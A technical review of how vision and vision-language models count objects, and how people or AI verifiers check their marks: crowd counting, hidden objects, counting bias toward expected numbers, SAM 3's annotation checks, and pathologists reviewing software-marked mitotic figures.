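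Falcon Perception-HD, which writes its answer as a list, has marked up to 600 objects in one answer. On the dense part of PBench, it scored 80.5 for its outlines, while SAM 3 scored 58.4. Chaybouti and colleagues doubted that reinforcement learning would help SAM 3. When they made SAM 3 choose its slots at random, even the best of eight attempts scored lower than its normal answer, so there were no better answers to reinforce.

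### Count Anything: a box counter and a point counter

*Count Anything* (Lei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a box counter limited to 200 slots with a point counter that doesn't have this limit. The box counter suits large, separate objects. The point counter starts from a fine grid of positions, so it can mark small objects that are close together. The final count is the number of points in the combined output.

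Lei and colleagues combine the set of points with the set of boxes. For each box, the software finds the point inside it closest to the box's centre. It keeps either that point or the centre, whichever has the higher confidence, and leaves all other points in the box alone. Simply adding the two sets would count many objects twice, and deleting every point inside a box would lose objects whenever the box encloses a group.

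If one sheep has a box and a point, one mark remains. If a box encloses two sheep and each has a point, two marks remain. But if the point counter puts two points on a sheep that also has a box, the rule removes at most one of the three marks, so at least one duplicate remains. If a box encloses two sheep but contains only one point, one sheep is left unmarked.

On test images ranging from street scenes to cells and bacterial colonies, the point counter alone was off by an average of 13.3 objects. Simply adding the boxes raised the error to 22.9, and the merging rule reduced it to 9.3. The best competing system was off by 23.4, but it was trained on different data. CountGD, an older system that Lei and colleagues retrained on their own data, was off by 13.2.

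These are errors in the total count, and Lei and colleagues didn't report how many points were on the right objects. The Decoder's *New AI model called "Count Anything" does exactly what it says* also reports that the team acknowledges it is hard to tell whether two predictions mark the same object in very dense scenes with many hidden objects.

### Locating heads in crowds

Crowds are hard for all these methods to count because people hide most of one another's bodies. On a standard set of crowd photographs, Count Anything was off by 55.9 people on average, while the network that Song and colleagues trained to put one point on each head was off by 48.1.

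*HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues, 2026) compares three programs that count people using boxes, outlines or head points, on video of pilgrims at the Hajj in Mecca. Annotators counted the people in 167 frames from nine videos. None of the programs had trained on this footage. The table gives the average error in people per frame.

| People in the frame | Boxes (YOLO-World) | Outlines (SAM3Count) | Head points (APGCC) |
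|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 30.3 | 16.4 | 135.8 |
| 100 to 300 | 100.2 | 62.1 | 184.3 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 304.8 | 308.1 | 114.9 |
| About 1,700 | 1,699.1 | 1,698.1 | 391.7 |

With about 1,700 people in view, the boxes and outlines missed almost everyone. The box detector needs to see most of a body. The outlines of neighbouring pilgrims merged, which was more likely because many of them wear similar white garments. SAM 3's limit of 200 slots can't explain this result, because SAM3Count, which builds on SAM 3, marked hardly anyone.

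The total from the outlines also tended to fall as the crowd grew (correlation −0.89), so someone who saw only the total could mistake a packed courtyard for a nearly empty one.

Heads are good targets for points because they stay visible from above. But in frames with fewer than 100 people, an average error of 136 means that more than half of the points were duplicates or marked places with no head. Extra points may also have offset missed heads in the denser frames. AlYabis and colleagues had only the number of people in each frame, not their positions, so they couldn't measure how many points were on heads.

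A vision-language model can also use head points without including them in its answer. Farazi and colleagues trained a Qwen model to state the number of people in crowd photographs, and it was off by 81.6 on average. They then ran Song and colleagues' network on each photograph and gave the model its total, printed as digits in a second picture. The average error fell to 62.7, lower than the network's own 84.5. When they gave the model a heat map of the heads instead, it did worse than with the photograph alone.

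The improved answer still contains only a number. The network located individual heads before the software added them up, so a developer could show the overseer those points too. The points wouldn't fully explain the answer, because the model can adjust the total it receives. But the model relied heavily on that total, and false numbers made its average error vary by as much as 877 people.

For the reference counts in the Hajj videos, the annotators left out people who were heavily hidden or only partly visible. Some of the surplus head points may therefore lie on these pilgrims, and a person checking crops would accept those points.

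## CAPTURe: counting objects hidden behind others

Whether hidden people like the pilgrims in the Hajj videos belong in a count depends on the question. When objects stand in front of one another, a count may answer any of three questions:

- How many objects are fully visible?
- How many are at least partly visible?
- How many must be there, including those that nobody can see?

An overseer can check the first two answers with crops, but for partly visible objects they also need a rule, such as the 90% limit in FSC-147. A mark on a completely hidden object is based on inference, and a crop around it shows only the object in front.

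### A stack of crates

Suppose a photograph shows a stack of crates from the front, four wide and three high. Twelve crates are visible, but if the stack is three crates deep everywhere, it holds 36. Either count is correct, depending on whether it includes the hidden crates.

To check the 12, an overseer looks at twelve crops and then searches the rest of the photograph for another crate. To check the 36, they also need evidence that the stack is three deep throughout. More photographs provide some of it:

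| Photographs | Crates in view | Crates inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 12 | 24 |
| Front and one side | 18 | 18 |
| Front, one side and top | 24 | 12 |
| All four sides and top | 32 | 4 |

The side photograph shows nine crates, but three stand at the corner and already appear in the front photograph, so it adds only six to the count. A model that marks both photographs could easily count the corner crates twice. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gives models a similar task. They see two views of an object made of blocks and must count every block once. All eight main models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, miscounted the blocks in at least one object.

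No photograph from outside shows the last four crates. The evidence for them is the regular pattern and the crates above them, which must be resting on something. An overseer who needs more evidence could ask for a delivery note or have someone unstack the crates.

If a model put 36 points on the front photograph, three on each crate front, a check for duplicates would reject 24 of them. Giving 12 points and stating separately that the stack is three deep would be more useful, because the overseer could then check the two claims in different ways.

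### The CAPTURe test

*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can count hidden objects when a regular pattern shows how many there must be. The team chose 924 photographs from FSC-147 in which the objects form a grid, a circle or another simple shape, and covered some of the objects with a black box. On average, a photograph has 61 objects, 14 of them behind the box. The team also generated 1,250 drawings of 5 to 15 dots or squares.

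The instructions told the models to assume that the pattern continues behind the box. Without a pattern, the question would have no definite answer. For example, a box over part of a random pile of coins might hide as many coins as there are elsewhere, or none.

The error for one image is

error = 100 × |true count − stated count| / (true count + stated count)

OpenAI's GPT-4o mistook the pattern of 20 bread rolls on a tray for a four-by-four grid and answered 16. Its error was 4/(20 + 16), or 11.1%, although it missed a fifth of the rolls. The percentages below therefore look smaller than ordinary percentage errors. An answer without a usable number scored 100%.

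| Model | Photographs | Photographs with box | Drawings | Drawings with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |

Every model did worse with the box, but the errors on uncovered photographs were already large. Much of the difficulty was ordinary counting.

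On a photograph with the average numbers of objects, a program that counted every visible object correctly and ignored the hidden ones would have an error of about 13%. All four models had higher errors than that on the covered photographs. CountGD, the older counting system that Lei and colleagues retrained for Count Anything, counts only visible objects. On the 149 photographs that were not in its training data, its error rose from 3.2% to 10.3% when the box was added, but it was still more accurate than all four models. The models improved when Pothiraj and colleagues gave them CountGD's total for the visible objects, but overall they still did worse than CountGD alone.

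Three students who were new to the task had errors of 3.8% on 100 covered photographs and 0.9% on 100 covered drawings. On the same images, the four models' errors averaged 26.8% and 15.0%.

Molmo's error on the drawings more than doubled when a box hid some of the objects, the largest rise of the four models. Molmo had learned to count by pointing at visible objects, which may have prepared it poorly for counting hidden ones. Pothiraj and colleagues scored only the totals, so it is unclear whether Molmo put any points on the box.

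GPT-4o answered 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, all numbers that form neat groups. An overseer who sees only the answer "12" can't tell whether the model worked out the pattern or defaulted to a familiar number. An explanation can help. For a photograph of 42 nuts, GPT-4o multiplied six by six to get 36, then added nine for a hidden three-by-three section and answered 45. An overseer could check the rows and columns, and ask whether the 36 already included the hidden nuts.

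### Giving the models coordinates

To separate the difficulty of seeing objects from the difficulty of inferring hidden ones, the team gave three of the models extra help with the covered photographs. They couldn't include Molmo because the lists of coordinates were too long for it.

| Model | No help | Coordinates of visible objects | Coordinates of all objects | Box painted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
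| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| InternVL2 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 29.3 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |

Given the coordinates of every object, a model only had to count the entries in a list. GPT-4o nearly managed this, while InternVL2 still made large errors. Given only the coordinates of the visible objects, the models had to work out the rest of the pattern. GPT-4o's error of 9.2% is below the roughly 13% expected if it had ignored the hidden objects, so it probably inferred some of them correctly.

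In the last column, an image generator replaced the box with a prediction of what was behind it. This helped Qwen2-VL most and made GPT-4o slightly worse. It could also mislead an overseer, because a crop would show a convincing but made-up object under each mark.

### Later work on hidden objects

The four models in CAPTURe date from 2024. *Counting Through Occlusion* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced CountOCC, specialised software that reduced the average count error on the CAPTURe photographs by 29% compared with the previous best method. CountOCC starts from CountGD and fills in the covered region internally, using the visible objects and a description of what to count. The user has to supply the outline of that region.

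CountOCC predicts separate counts for visible and hidden objects and adds them. An overseer who received both numbers could check the first against the image and treat the second as an estimate. Arib and colleagues also point out that continuing a pattern doesn't work in natural scenes where objects are irregularly placed. For example, when a barn hides part of a flock, the visible part doesn't determine how many sheep are behind it.

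For loose parts in a bin, Dumery, Etté and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Counting of Stacked Objects in Industrial Inspection*, replace the pattern with a formula:

count = volume of the stack × share of it that is filled / volume of one part

If a stack takes up 500 litres, the parts fill 60% of that space and each part has a volume of 0.25 litres, the count is 500 × 0.6 / 0.25 = 1,200. The software reconstructs the stack's volume from photographs from several angles. A network estimates the filled share from the depth of the gaps visible at the top, since deep gaps indicate loose packing. In one example, the method estimated 119 chocolates when there were 131.

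This method does not mark each object, but an overseer can check the inputs to the formula by measuring the bin and looking up the size of one part. They also have to accept that the parts are nearly identical and packed about equally densely at the bottom and the top. If the filled share is 10% too high, so is the count. Weighing the bin does not always work, because many parts are too light to count reliably by weight and some stacks are too heavy to move onto a scale.

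Newer vision-language models have trouble even with partly visible objects. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) includes 103 questions about photographs with heavy overlap, where the intersection over union exceeds 0.85. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 65.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.7% of ordinary counting questions. The much smaller Gemma3-4B answered 26.2% and 61.0% correctly. The two sets of photographs come from different sources, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

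The team had also removed images where it was unclear whether a hidden object should count, so the test is easier than counting objects in everyday photographs.

### Counting what is expected

A model can also make the opposite error, giving the usual number when the image plainly shows a different one. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the legs.

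The models had counted correctly on every unaltered image in a preliminary test. On the altered animals, they were right 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their answers gave the usual number of legs. GPT-5, which the team tested later, was right 4.8% of the time. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds were right 94% of the time.

At least one model does encode information about the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of a small LLaVA-OneVision model. The classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, while the complete model did no better than guessing and almost always answered "four".

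#### Asking for marks, and training for them

Telling the five models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%. But Owusu and Sheshappanavar report that vision-language models often match or beat specialised counting software when told to locate objects first. The instruction may work better when the model isn't strongly biased toward a particular number.

Models trained to point did far better. Moondream-2B, a small model whose counting function returns only a list of coordinates, was right for 74% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B was right 49% of the time overall and 90% when it pointed. Molmo-7B-D was right 46% of the time overall and 83% when it pointed.

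The Molmo models were free to point or not, so they may have pointed on the easier images. Across all the tests, they pointed in about half of their answers, and more often when told to "count the legs" than when asked "how many legs". An overseer who wants marks should ask for them explicitly. Pointing also didn't help with some other altered images, such as car and shoe logos with an extra stripe or ring, where Molmo-72B stayed at about 9%.

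#### Missing parts and extra parts

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found a smaller but still large effect. It tested sixteen models on 554 new pairs of images, each with a normal and an altered version of something familiar, such as a car with six wheels. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on the normal images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. The majority vote of 25 people per image was correct for 97.5% of the altered images.

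In about three quarters of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised their average to only 53.8%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points in the four models for which the team switched on longer reasoning.

The models were much more likely to overlook a removed part than an added one. When the edit removed a part, they gave the usual number 64 to 67% of the time, compared with 22 to 36% when it added one.

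When a model marks each object it counts, overcounting, the more common error, is also the easier one for an overseer to catch. A model that claims four legs on a three-legged cat has to put the fourth point on empty space or on a leg that already has a point. If it claims four legs on a five-legged dog, all four points can be correct, and the overseer has to look for the fifth leg. Alzahrani and colleagues asked only for numbers, so they didn't test whether models would place a false point or detect the error when they tried to place it.

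Deng and colleagues tested models on 163 questions of this kind, about images such as a lobster with one claw. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.6% correctly, Kimi-K2.6 48.5% and Gemma3-4B 19.0%. Google's own image generator made the pictures, but that probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead. A Gemini model also made the altered animals in the earlier test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every one of them wrong.

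Another 200 questions use lookalikes, such as real and plastic apples in the same picture. On these, GPT-5.5 scored 76.0% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.5%. An overseer will notice that a mark is on a plastic apple only if the crop is sharp enough to show the material.

If the overseer is a model, it may share the expectation that caused the error. Vo and colleagues showed their five models the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always "no", but the models gave it only 12% of the time. Across all the kinds of picture in the study, removing the background from the altered images raised counting accuracy from 17% to 38%. A model that checks marks might therefore do better with close crops than with the whole picture.

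## SAM 3: checking each mark, checking for missing ones, and deciding what one object is

SAM 3, Meta's November 2025 model, has 200 slots and outlines every object that matches a phrase. Its developers wanted training images in which every outline was good and no instance lacked one. Meta trained two models to help with these checks, one to check each outline from crops and another to check the whole picture for missing outlines. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and reports how well people and models did at each check.

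### Two checks and a repair

For each image, one model proposed phrases and another, usually an earlier version of SAM 3, outlined whatever seemed to match them. Three steps followed:

1. **Mask verification.** A checker accepts or rejects each outline. A good outline is on the right kind of thing and follows its edge without holes or missing parts.
2. **Exhaustivity verification.** A checker looks at the accepted outlines together and decides whether any instance still lacks one.
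3. **Correction.** If something is missing, a person adds outlines by clicking on the objects.

Suppose a picture holds 20 sheep, and the model outlines 17 of them and two rocks. The first checker rejects the rocks. The second, who checks only for missing objects, reports that some sheep have no outline. A third person then outlines the three missing sheep.

When objects are too small or too close together to separate, the person draws a group outline and labels it as covering more than one instance. The set of outlines is then complete, because it covers every part of the image that matches the phrase, but it doesn't give an exact count. If 15 sheep have their own outlines and the rest share a group outline, the data support only a count of "at least 17", since a group has at least two members.

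Lei and colleagues found similar group labels in the older datasets they combined to train Count Anything. Counting a group label as one object would have made the total too low, and skipping it would have left objects out. So if a street scene had both ordinary labels and a group label for cars, they didn't use any of its cars.

SAM 3's first check is applied to each outline separately, so two outlines on the same sheep can both pass. The second is only for finding sheep without an outline. Neither check is meant to find duplicates, but software deletes heavily overlapping outlines before the checks.

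### People and models as checkers

At first, people did both checks. Carion and colleagues then used these human answers to train two AI verifiers, both based on Meta's Llama 3.2. The mask verifier gets two crops, a wide one with a box around the object and a close one with the outline drawn in. The exhaustivity verifier gets the whole image with a box around each accepted object.

To measure accuracy, the team took jobs that several people had done, set one person's answer aside, and treated the majority of the other answers as correct. The table shows how often that one person and the AI verifier agreed with the majority.

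| Check | Human | AI verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Is this outline good and on the right thing? | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Does every instance have an outline? | 81.8% | 81.1% |

The AI verifiers were about as reliable as one trained person, but one trained person disagreed with the majority on a quarter of the outlines. The checkers chose from different lists of answers in the two tasks, and many disputes about outlines were probably about how neat an outline had to be, so the higher figures in the second row don't show that missing objects are easier to judge than bad outlines.

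Accuracy on the exhaustivity check also varied widely. People scored 91.5% on web images with common kinds of object but 73.8% on a set of stock photographs, which tend to contain more objects. The AI verifier scored 88.4% and 76.8% on the same two sets.

A checker can have high overall accuracy and still miss every incomplete set. If nine sets in ten are complete, a checker that always answers "complete" is right 90% of the time. An overseer should test a checker on sets with known omissions before relying on it.

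#### New kinds of picture

When Carion and colleagues moved to a new kind of image or phrase, the mask verifier usually did as well as people without extra training, but the exhaustivity verifier usually did worse than people until it was trained on a few thousand examples of the new kind labeled by people.

One plausible reason is that the exhaustivity check requires more knowledge of the objects. If the phrase is "pastille", a kind of sweet, a verifier judging one outline only has to decide whether the sweet inside it is a pastille. To confirm that none is missing, it has to recognise every other pastille in the picture without an outline to guide it, including those that look least like the ones it knows. Someone who uses AI checkers on unfamiliar images should therefore assign people to look for missing objects first.

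#### Time saved

The team timed four ways of outlining objects in images of food and drink, using SAM 3 and verifiers that had not been trained on such images. Many of the phrases named something that wasn't in the picture. The table gives the human time per phrase in seconds.

| Procedure | Thing present | Thing absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person outlines everything from scratch | 236 | 71 | 90 |
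| A person starts from SAM 3's outlines | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People do both checks and the correction | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI does both checks, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

The average time fell by about three quarters, from 90 seconds to 23. This average is calculated with the thing absent in 88.5% of cases, as in SAM 3's main training data. In those cases the time fell from 71 seconds to 6, which accounts for 0.885 × (71 − 6) ≈ 58 of the 67 seconds saved. When there was something to outline, the time fell by only about a third, which is a better guide to the time saved for someone who already knows that the field contains sheep.

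The result was different for video, where people who checked and corrected SAM 3's proposals took 40% longer than people who started from scratch, but they outlined 9% more objects. Carion and colleagues suggest that the proposals drew attention to places where an object might be. In Hollingworth and colleagues' experiment, however, people who had found an easy face were more likely to miss a harder one. Existing marks may help if the procedure makes people keep searching, though the extra time could also explain the gain in video.

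### Checking the model's own answers

The AI verifiers can also check SAM 3's answers after training. Carion and colleagues tested this with a score that combines two measures:

score = 100 × F1 for outlines × correlation for presence

The F1, shown as a percentage in the table, covers only images that contain the thing. The correlation measures how well the model distinguishes those images from images without it, and a perfect result is 1.

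| System | Score | Presence | Outline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 54.0 | 0.82 | 65.9 |
| With exhaustivity verifier | 61.2 | 0.86 | 70.8 |
| With mask verifier as well | 62.3 | 0.87 | 71.1 |
| Human | 72.8 | 0.94 | 77.0 |

The two verifiers together closed nearly half the gap between SAM 3 and people. The exhaustivity verifier didn't search for missed instances in this test, so the first gain, from 54.0 to 61.2, didn't come from finding them.

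SAM 3 estimates the probability that the thing is anywhere in the image, and multiplies each outline's own score by this presence score. An outline counts only if the product is above 0.5. Carion and colleagues replaced the presence score with one from the exhaustivity verifier. They gave the verifier the image without any boxes and had it judge whether anything was missing. If nothing is missing from an empty set, the thing must be absent, so

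presence = 1 − probability of "nothing missing", given no boxes

Suppose SAM 3 outlines a sheep with a score of 0.6 and estimates presence at 0.8. The product is 0.48, which is too low for the outline to count. If the verifier puts presence at 0.95, the product becomes 0.57 and the outline counts. A better presence score can raise the F1 for outlines in this way. But a higher presence score raises the score of every outline for that phrase, including phantoms, and can't add an outline for a sheep that SAM 3 missed.

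The new presence score raised the combined score only from 60.3 to 61.3 in the test's crowded scenes, where missed objects are a particular concern. It raised the combined score from 54.2 to 71.1 for phrases with an attribute, such as "pink rose".

The mask verifier then removed outlines it rated as bad, which added the last 1.1 points overall. Neither step added outlines for missed objects. When the team used AI verifiers alone to clean training data for food and drink, the result was worse than data that people had corrected, mainly because some objects still had no outline.

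Carion and colleagues leave out the presence score when counting, because someone who asks how many sheep there are usually knows that there are some. On CountBench, a test with up to ten objects per image, this raised an early version's accuracy from 89.3% to 94.0%.

### Where one object ends

Both checks assume that the checkers agree on what the phrase covers. Carion and colleagues list several reasons they may not. A "mouse" can be an animal or a device, people differ on what is "large", and a mirror may or may not include its frame.

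Including the frame in an outline doesn't change the number of mirrors, but it can make a correct count look wrong in a test. Suppose a square mirror is 100 pixels wide, including a 10-pixel frame on each side. A person outlines the whole mirror, and the model outlines only the glass. The intersection over union of the two outlines is 80²/100² = 0.64. SAM 3's F1 is an average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the model's outline passes only the first three. At the other seven, the test counts the model's outline as a false mark and the mirror as missed.

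In other cases the unclear boundary changes the count. Trained annotators who outlined the same images for SAM 3's test gave different numbers of houses, pieces of broccoli and swimfins. One person may outline a whole head of broccoli where another outlines five florets.

Poor visibility makes this worse. In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026), some annotators drew one outline around several objects, while others outlined bright spots on a single rock as separate objects. Annotators also missed more objects as the water became murkier.

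#### Three annotators and no single answer

For SAM 3's main test, three people worked separately and from scratch to outline the objects matching each phrase. A model's answer is scored against whichever of the three sets of outlines it matches best.

Carion and colleagues also measured how well the people agreed. The combined score was 76.2 when they compared the two most similar sets for each image, and 55.5 when they picked two of the three at random. The score drops even if two people only trace the same edge differently, so 55.5 doesn't mean that the counts differed in almost half of the images. But the correlation for presence also dropped, from 0.99 to 0.87, so some pairs disagreed even on whether the thing was in the picture.

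If trained people can't agree on which objects to count, a count can be correct only under one reading of the question. Using the best match avoids penalising a model for a reading that one of the annotators shared, but it is generous. If the three annotators outline one, five and six pieces of broccoli, a model that matches any of them gets full marks, even if the person who asked meant a different reading. Taking the best of three comparisons also hides some carelessness, since one annotator's slip matters less when there are two others to match.

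An overseer who gets two different counts has to consider that one may be wrong or that the image may be ambiguous. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which proposes a way to measure agreement between annotators, treats a disagreement over whether an object exists as a sign of ambiguity, not as a definite error by one of them. If one person marks 47 sheep and another marks 46, the overseer can use the marks to find where they disagree and look there before deciding who is wrong.

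People often disagree about counts even when the numbers are small. In *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties*, Kolari, Khojasteh and colleagues (2025) collected 1,080 counting questions with answers of no more than ten. A second person's answers matched the first person's on only 70% of them. Sometimes the question was unclear. For example, a knife with a metal blade and a wooden handle might or might not count as a metal object. Sometimes the picture was unclear, as when only part of a chair was visible.

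A third person then reworded or replaced the disputed questions. Even so, two newcomers answered only 74% of a sample correctly. Kolari and colleagues examined 25 questions that both the best model and at least one newcomer got wrong, and traced 16 of the human mistakes to unclear criteria. Many of the questions were unusually abstract, such as how many items were breakable, so people would probably agree more often when counting ordinary objects such as sheep.

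#### Making the model choose

A model that learns from people who interpret the same thing differently may give several interpretations at once. Without a remedy, SAM 3 tended to do this, producing overlapping outlines that couldn't all be right.

Carion and colleagues therefore trained two versions of the part of the model that scores outlines. Each training example updated only the version with the smaller error, so the two came to specialise in different readings. For example, given "large circular shape", they selected different things in the same photograph. Another small component was trained to predict which version was more likely to be right, and SAM 3 uses that version. This reduced the number of overlapping instances by 15%.

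That figure measures how much less often the outlines conflict, not how much more often the count is right. Choosing one interpretation also hides the other from the user. An overseer might prefer to see both, with a count for each.

SAM 3 has a related problem with groups. Given five sheep standing together, it may outline each sheep and also the whole flock, which makes six outlines. Ordinary intersection over union is poor at detecting this overlap because its value is low. If the sheep are the same size and the flock's outline covers exactly those five, the value for each sheep and the flock is only 1/5 = 0.2. Carion and colleagues instead divided the shared area by the area of the smaller outline, which gives 1, and removed one of the two outlines whenever this ratio exceeded 0.5. On PixMo-Count, this raised an early version's accuracy from 76.9% to 86.3%.

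The procedure normally keeps the outline with the higher confidence. If that is the outline around the whole flock, the procedure removes the outlines of all five sheep and the count drops to one.

### Counting what the asker means

A model also has to work out which objects the question is about. *Can Current AI Models Count What We Mean, Not What They See?* (Nguyen, Huang and Hoai, 2025) tests this with PairTally, a set of 681 photographs. Each photograph shows two kinds of object, and the model must count only one. About half of the pairs are quite different, such as mahjong tiles and poker chips, and the rest are close variants, such as AA and AAA batteries.

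Specialised counting software often included the wrong objects. CountGD overcounted in 83% of the images, and in 57% its answer was closer to the total of both kinds than to the number of the requested kind. The four open vision-language models mostly undercounted. Explicitly telling them not to count the other kind didn't help and often made their answers worse.

On photographs with two quite different kinds of object, CountGD was off by 39.8 objects and Qwen2.5-VL by 46.4. Both did worse than always answering with the average count, which would have been off by 39.4.

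*CountGD++* (2025) and *CountEx* (2026) describe systems that let the user give examples of what to leave out of the count. Both systems improved on earlier results on PairTally. CountGD++ was more accurate when it received examples of what to count and what to leave out than when it received only examples of what to count.

Liu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Count Anything at Any Granularity*, tested this more systematically with computer-generated scenes. With one kind of object in the scene, CountGD was off by 7.7 on average and Rex-Omni by 6.9. When the scene also contained the same objects in another colour or size, the errors rose to 24.5 and 23.3. These scenes had fewer objects to count, so a model that followed the question equally well in both sets should have had smaller errors here. Gemini 3 Flash's error did fall, from 6.0 to 4.6, but it gave only a number and no marks.

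#### Grapes or bunches

The same objects can also have two correct counts, depending on the unit. For *Counting Beyond Instances*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,330 photographs of grouped objects, such as grapes in bunches, shoes in pairs and plates in stacks. On average, a photograph has 67 individual objects and eight groups.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was off by an average of 15.9 when counting individuals and 5.5 when counting groups. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was off by 22.1 and 10.3. A few very large errors account for much of Claude's average for groups, as would happen if it sometimes counted grapes instead of bunches.

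Training on one unit can make a counter almost useless for the other. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of CountGD only on individuals and another only on groups:

| Training | Error for individuals | Error for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals only | 10.9 | 61.7 |
| Groups only | 74.0 | 1.4 |

A mark on a single grape is correct if the question is about grapes, but it is a duplicate if the question is about bunches and another grape in the same bunch is also marked. An overseer can't tell which without knowing whether to count grapes or bunches.

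Both photo tests leave out the hardest cases. Wang and colleagues excluded pictures in which it was unclear where one group ended and the next began. Nguyen and colleagues dropped a pairing of large and small M&Ms in several colours, because a model given three sweets as examples couldn't know whether their colour mattered. Everyday requests may be less clear than the test questions.

### A rule written in advance

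Many of these disputes would disappear if the person asking for a count first wrote down what to include. For its 2,000 counting questions, *CompareBench* (2025), a set of visual tests, instructs models to count every clearly identifiable instance, include partly hidden or cropped objects if they are still recognisable, and leave out reflections.

Suppose a photograph shows 40 adult sheep entirely in view, five lambs, and two more adults that the edge of the picture cuts in half. The count can be 40, 42, 45 or 47, depending on whether lambs and cropped animals are included. A short rule would select one of these numbers:

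- Count live sheep of any age, but no reflections.
- Count a partly hidden or cropped animal only if its head is visible.
- If two animals touch, count two only if two separate bodies are visible.
- Mark anything doubtful separately as "unclear".

If the heads of both cropped sheep are outside the picture, the answer is 45. A mark on either of those sheep is then a phantom, and an unmarked lamb is an omission.

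The rule matters most for the exhaustivity check, because an overseer searching the rest of the field needs to know beforehand whether an unmarked lamb would be a mistake. When a lamb is marked, the overseer checking that mark will at least notice that there is a question about lambs. Writing the rule before anyone counts also helps, because otherwise a person who overlooked the two cropped sheep could decide afterwards that cropped animals didn't count.

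Rules about categories need the same care. In some of SAM 3's training data, Carion and colleagues made sure that every canoe was also labelled as a boat. But a harbour master counting the boats that need a mooring might prefer to leave canoes out.

A rule can't supply information that the picture doesn't contain. *NumBench* (2026), a test of whether image generators draw the requested number of objects, had three people count the objects in 14,400 images. When objects were merged, they counted the visible bodies if they could separate them, and they could mark a case as ambiguous. They still disagreed more often in crowded scenes, and the benchmark's developers don't treat counts between 51 and 100 as equally precise.

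For such scenes, a range is more accurate than a single number. If 45 sheep clearly meet the rule and three pale shapes on the hillside might be sheep, the answer is 45 to 48, with the three doubtful marks listed separately. The overseer can ask for a sharper crop of those three places, or accept the range if the difference doesn't matter.

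## Mitotic counts: pathologists checking cells marked by software

Pathologists grade many tumours partly by counting the cells that are dividing. They call such a cell a mitotic figure and the total the mitotic count. In breast cancer, a count of up to 7 in 10 microscope fields scores 1, 8 to 15 scores 2, and 16 or more scores 3, so one cell can change the score.

Software can now draw a box around each likely mitotic figure, and the pathologist decides which cells to count. The pathologist sees both the boxes and the image, and has to reject boxes that don't contain a mitotic figure while also looking for any the software missed. Meta's annotators did these two checks separately for SAM 3.

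Marks plausibly help people remove false detections but lead them to overlook cells the software missed, because they look at the marked cells and neglect the rest. The evidence is stronger for the second effect than for the first.

### Look-alike cells and the reference count

A mitotic figure looks like a dark clump with a characteristic shape, but dying cells, deformed nuclei and inflammatory cells can look much the same. In earlier studies, pathologists' counts of the same areas differed by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3, according to Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility*.

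Since experts disagree so much, a majority vote among them is a weak reference. It tends to include the obvious cells and leave out the doubtful ones. Bertram and colleagues therefore washed the ordinary stain out of their slides and applied an antibody that binds to a protein in dividing cells. They then aligned the scans made before and after restaining to find each cell in both.

The antibody misses some cells in the last phase of division, so a pathologist added the unmistakable ones by eye. The antibody also reveals cells that are extremely hard to recognise in the ordinary stain, so even someone reading that stain carefully will miss some cells in this reference.

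### Counting with and without marks

Pantanowitz, Hartman and colleagues tested 24 readers, from trainees to board-certified pathologists, on 140 microscope fields from breast tumours (*Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses*, 2020). Each reader saw every field twice, four weeks apart, once with the software's boxes and once without. For the reference, a cell counted as mitotic if at least four of seven other pathologists had marked it.

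Bertram and colleagues had 23 pathologists count mitotic figures in skin tumours from 50 dogs, in three rounds. The pathologists chose the area to count in the first round, and the software chose it in the second. In the third, the pathologists counted the software's area again, this time with its boxes. The table compares the second and third rounds for the 40 tumours with a usable antibody reference, and adds up the errors of all the pathologists.

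| | Breast, no marks | Breast, marks | Dog, no marks | Dog, marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 3,572 | 2,502 | 23,107 | 14,256 |
| Phantoms | 3,587 | 2,899 | 10,981 | 10,582 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

In the breast study, the marks also cut the median time per field from 36 to 26 seconds. Bertram and colleagues didn't measure time. Their pathologists always counted with the boxes last, sometimes only days after the previous round, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

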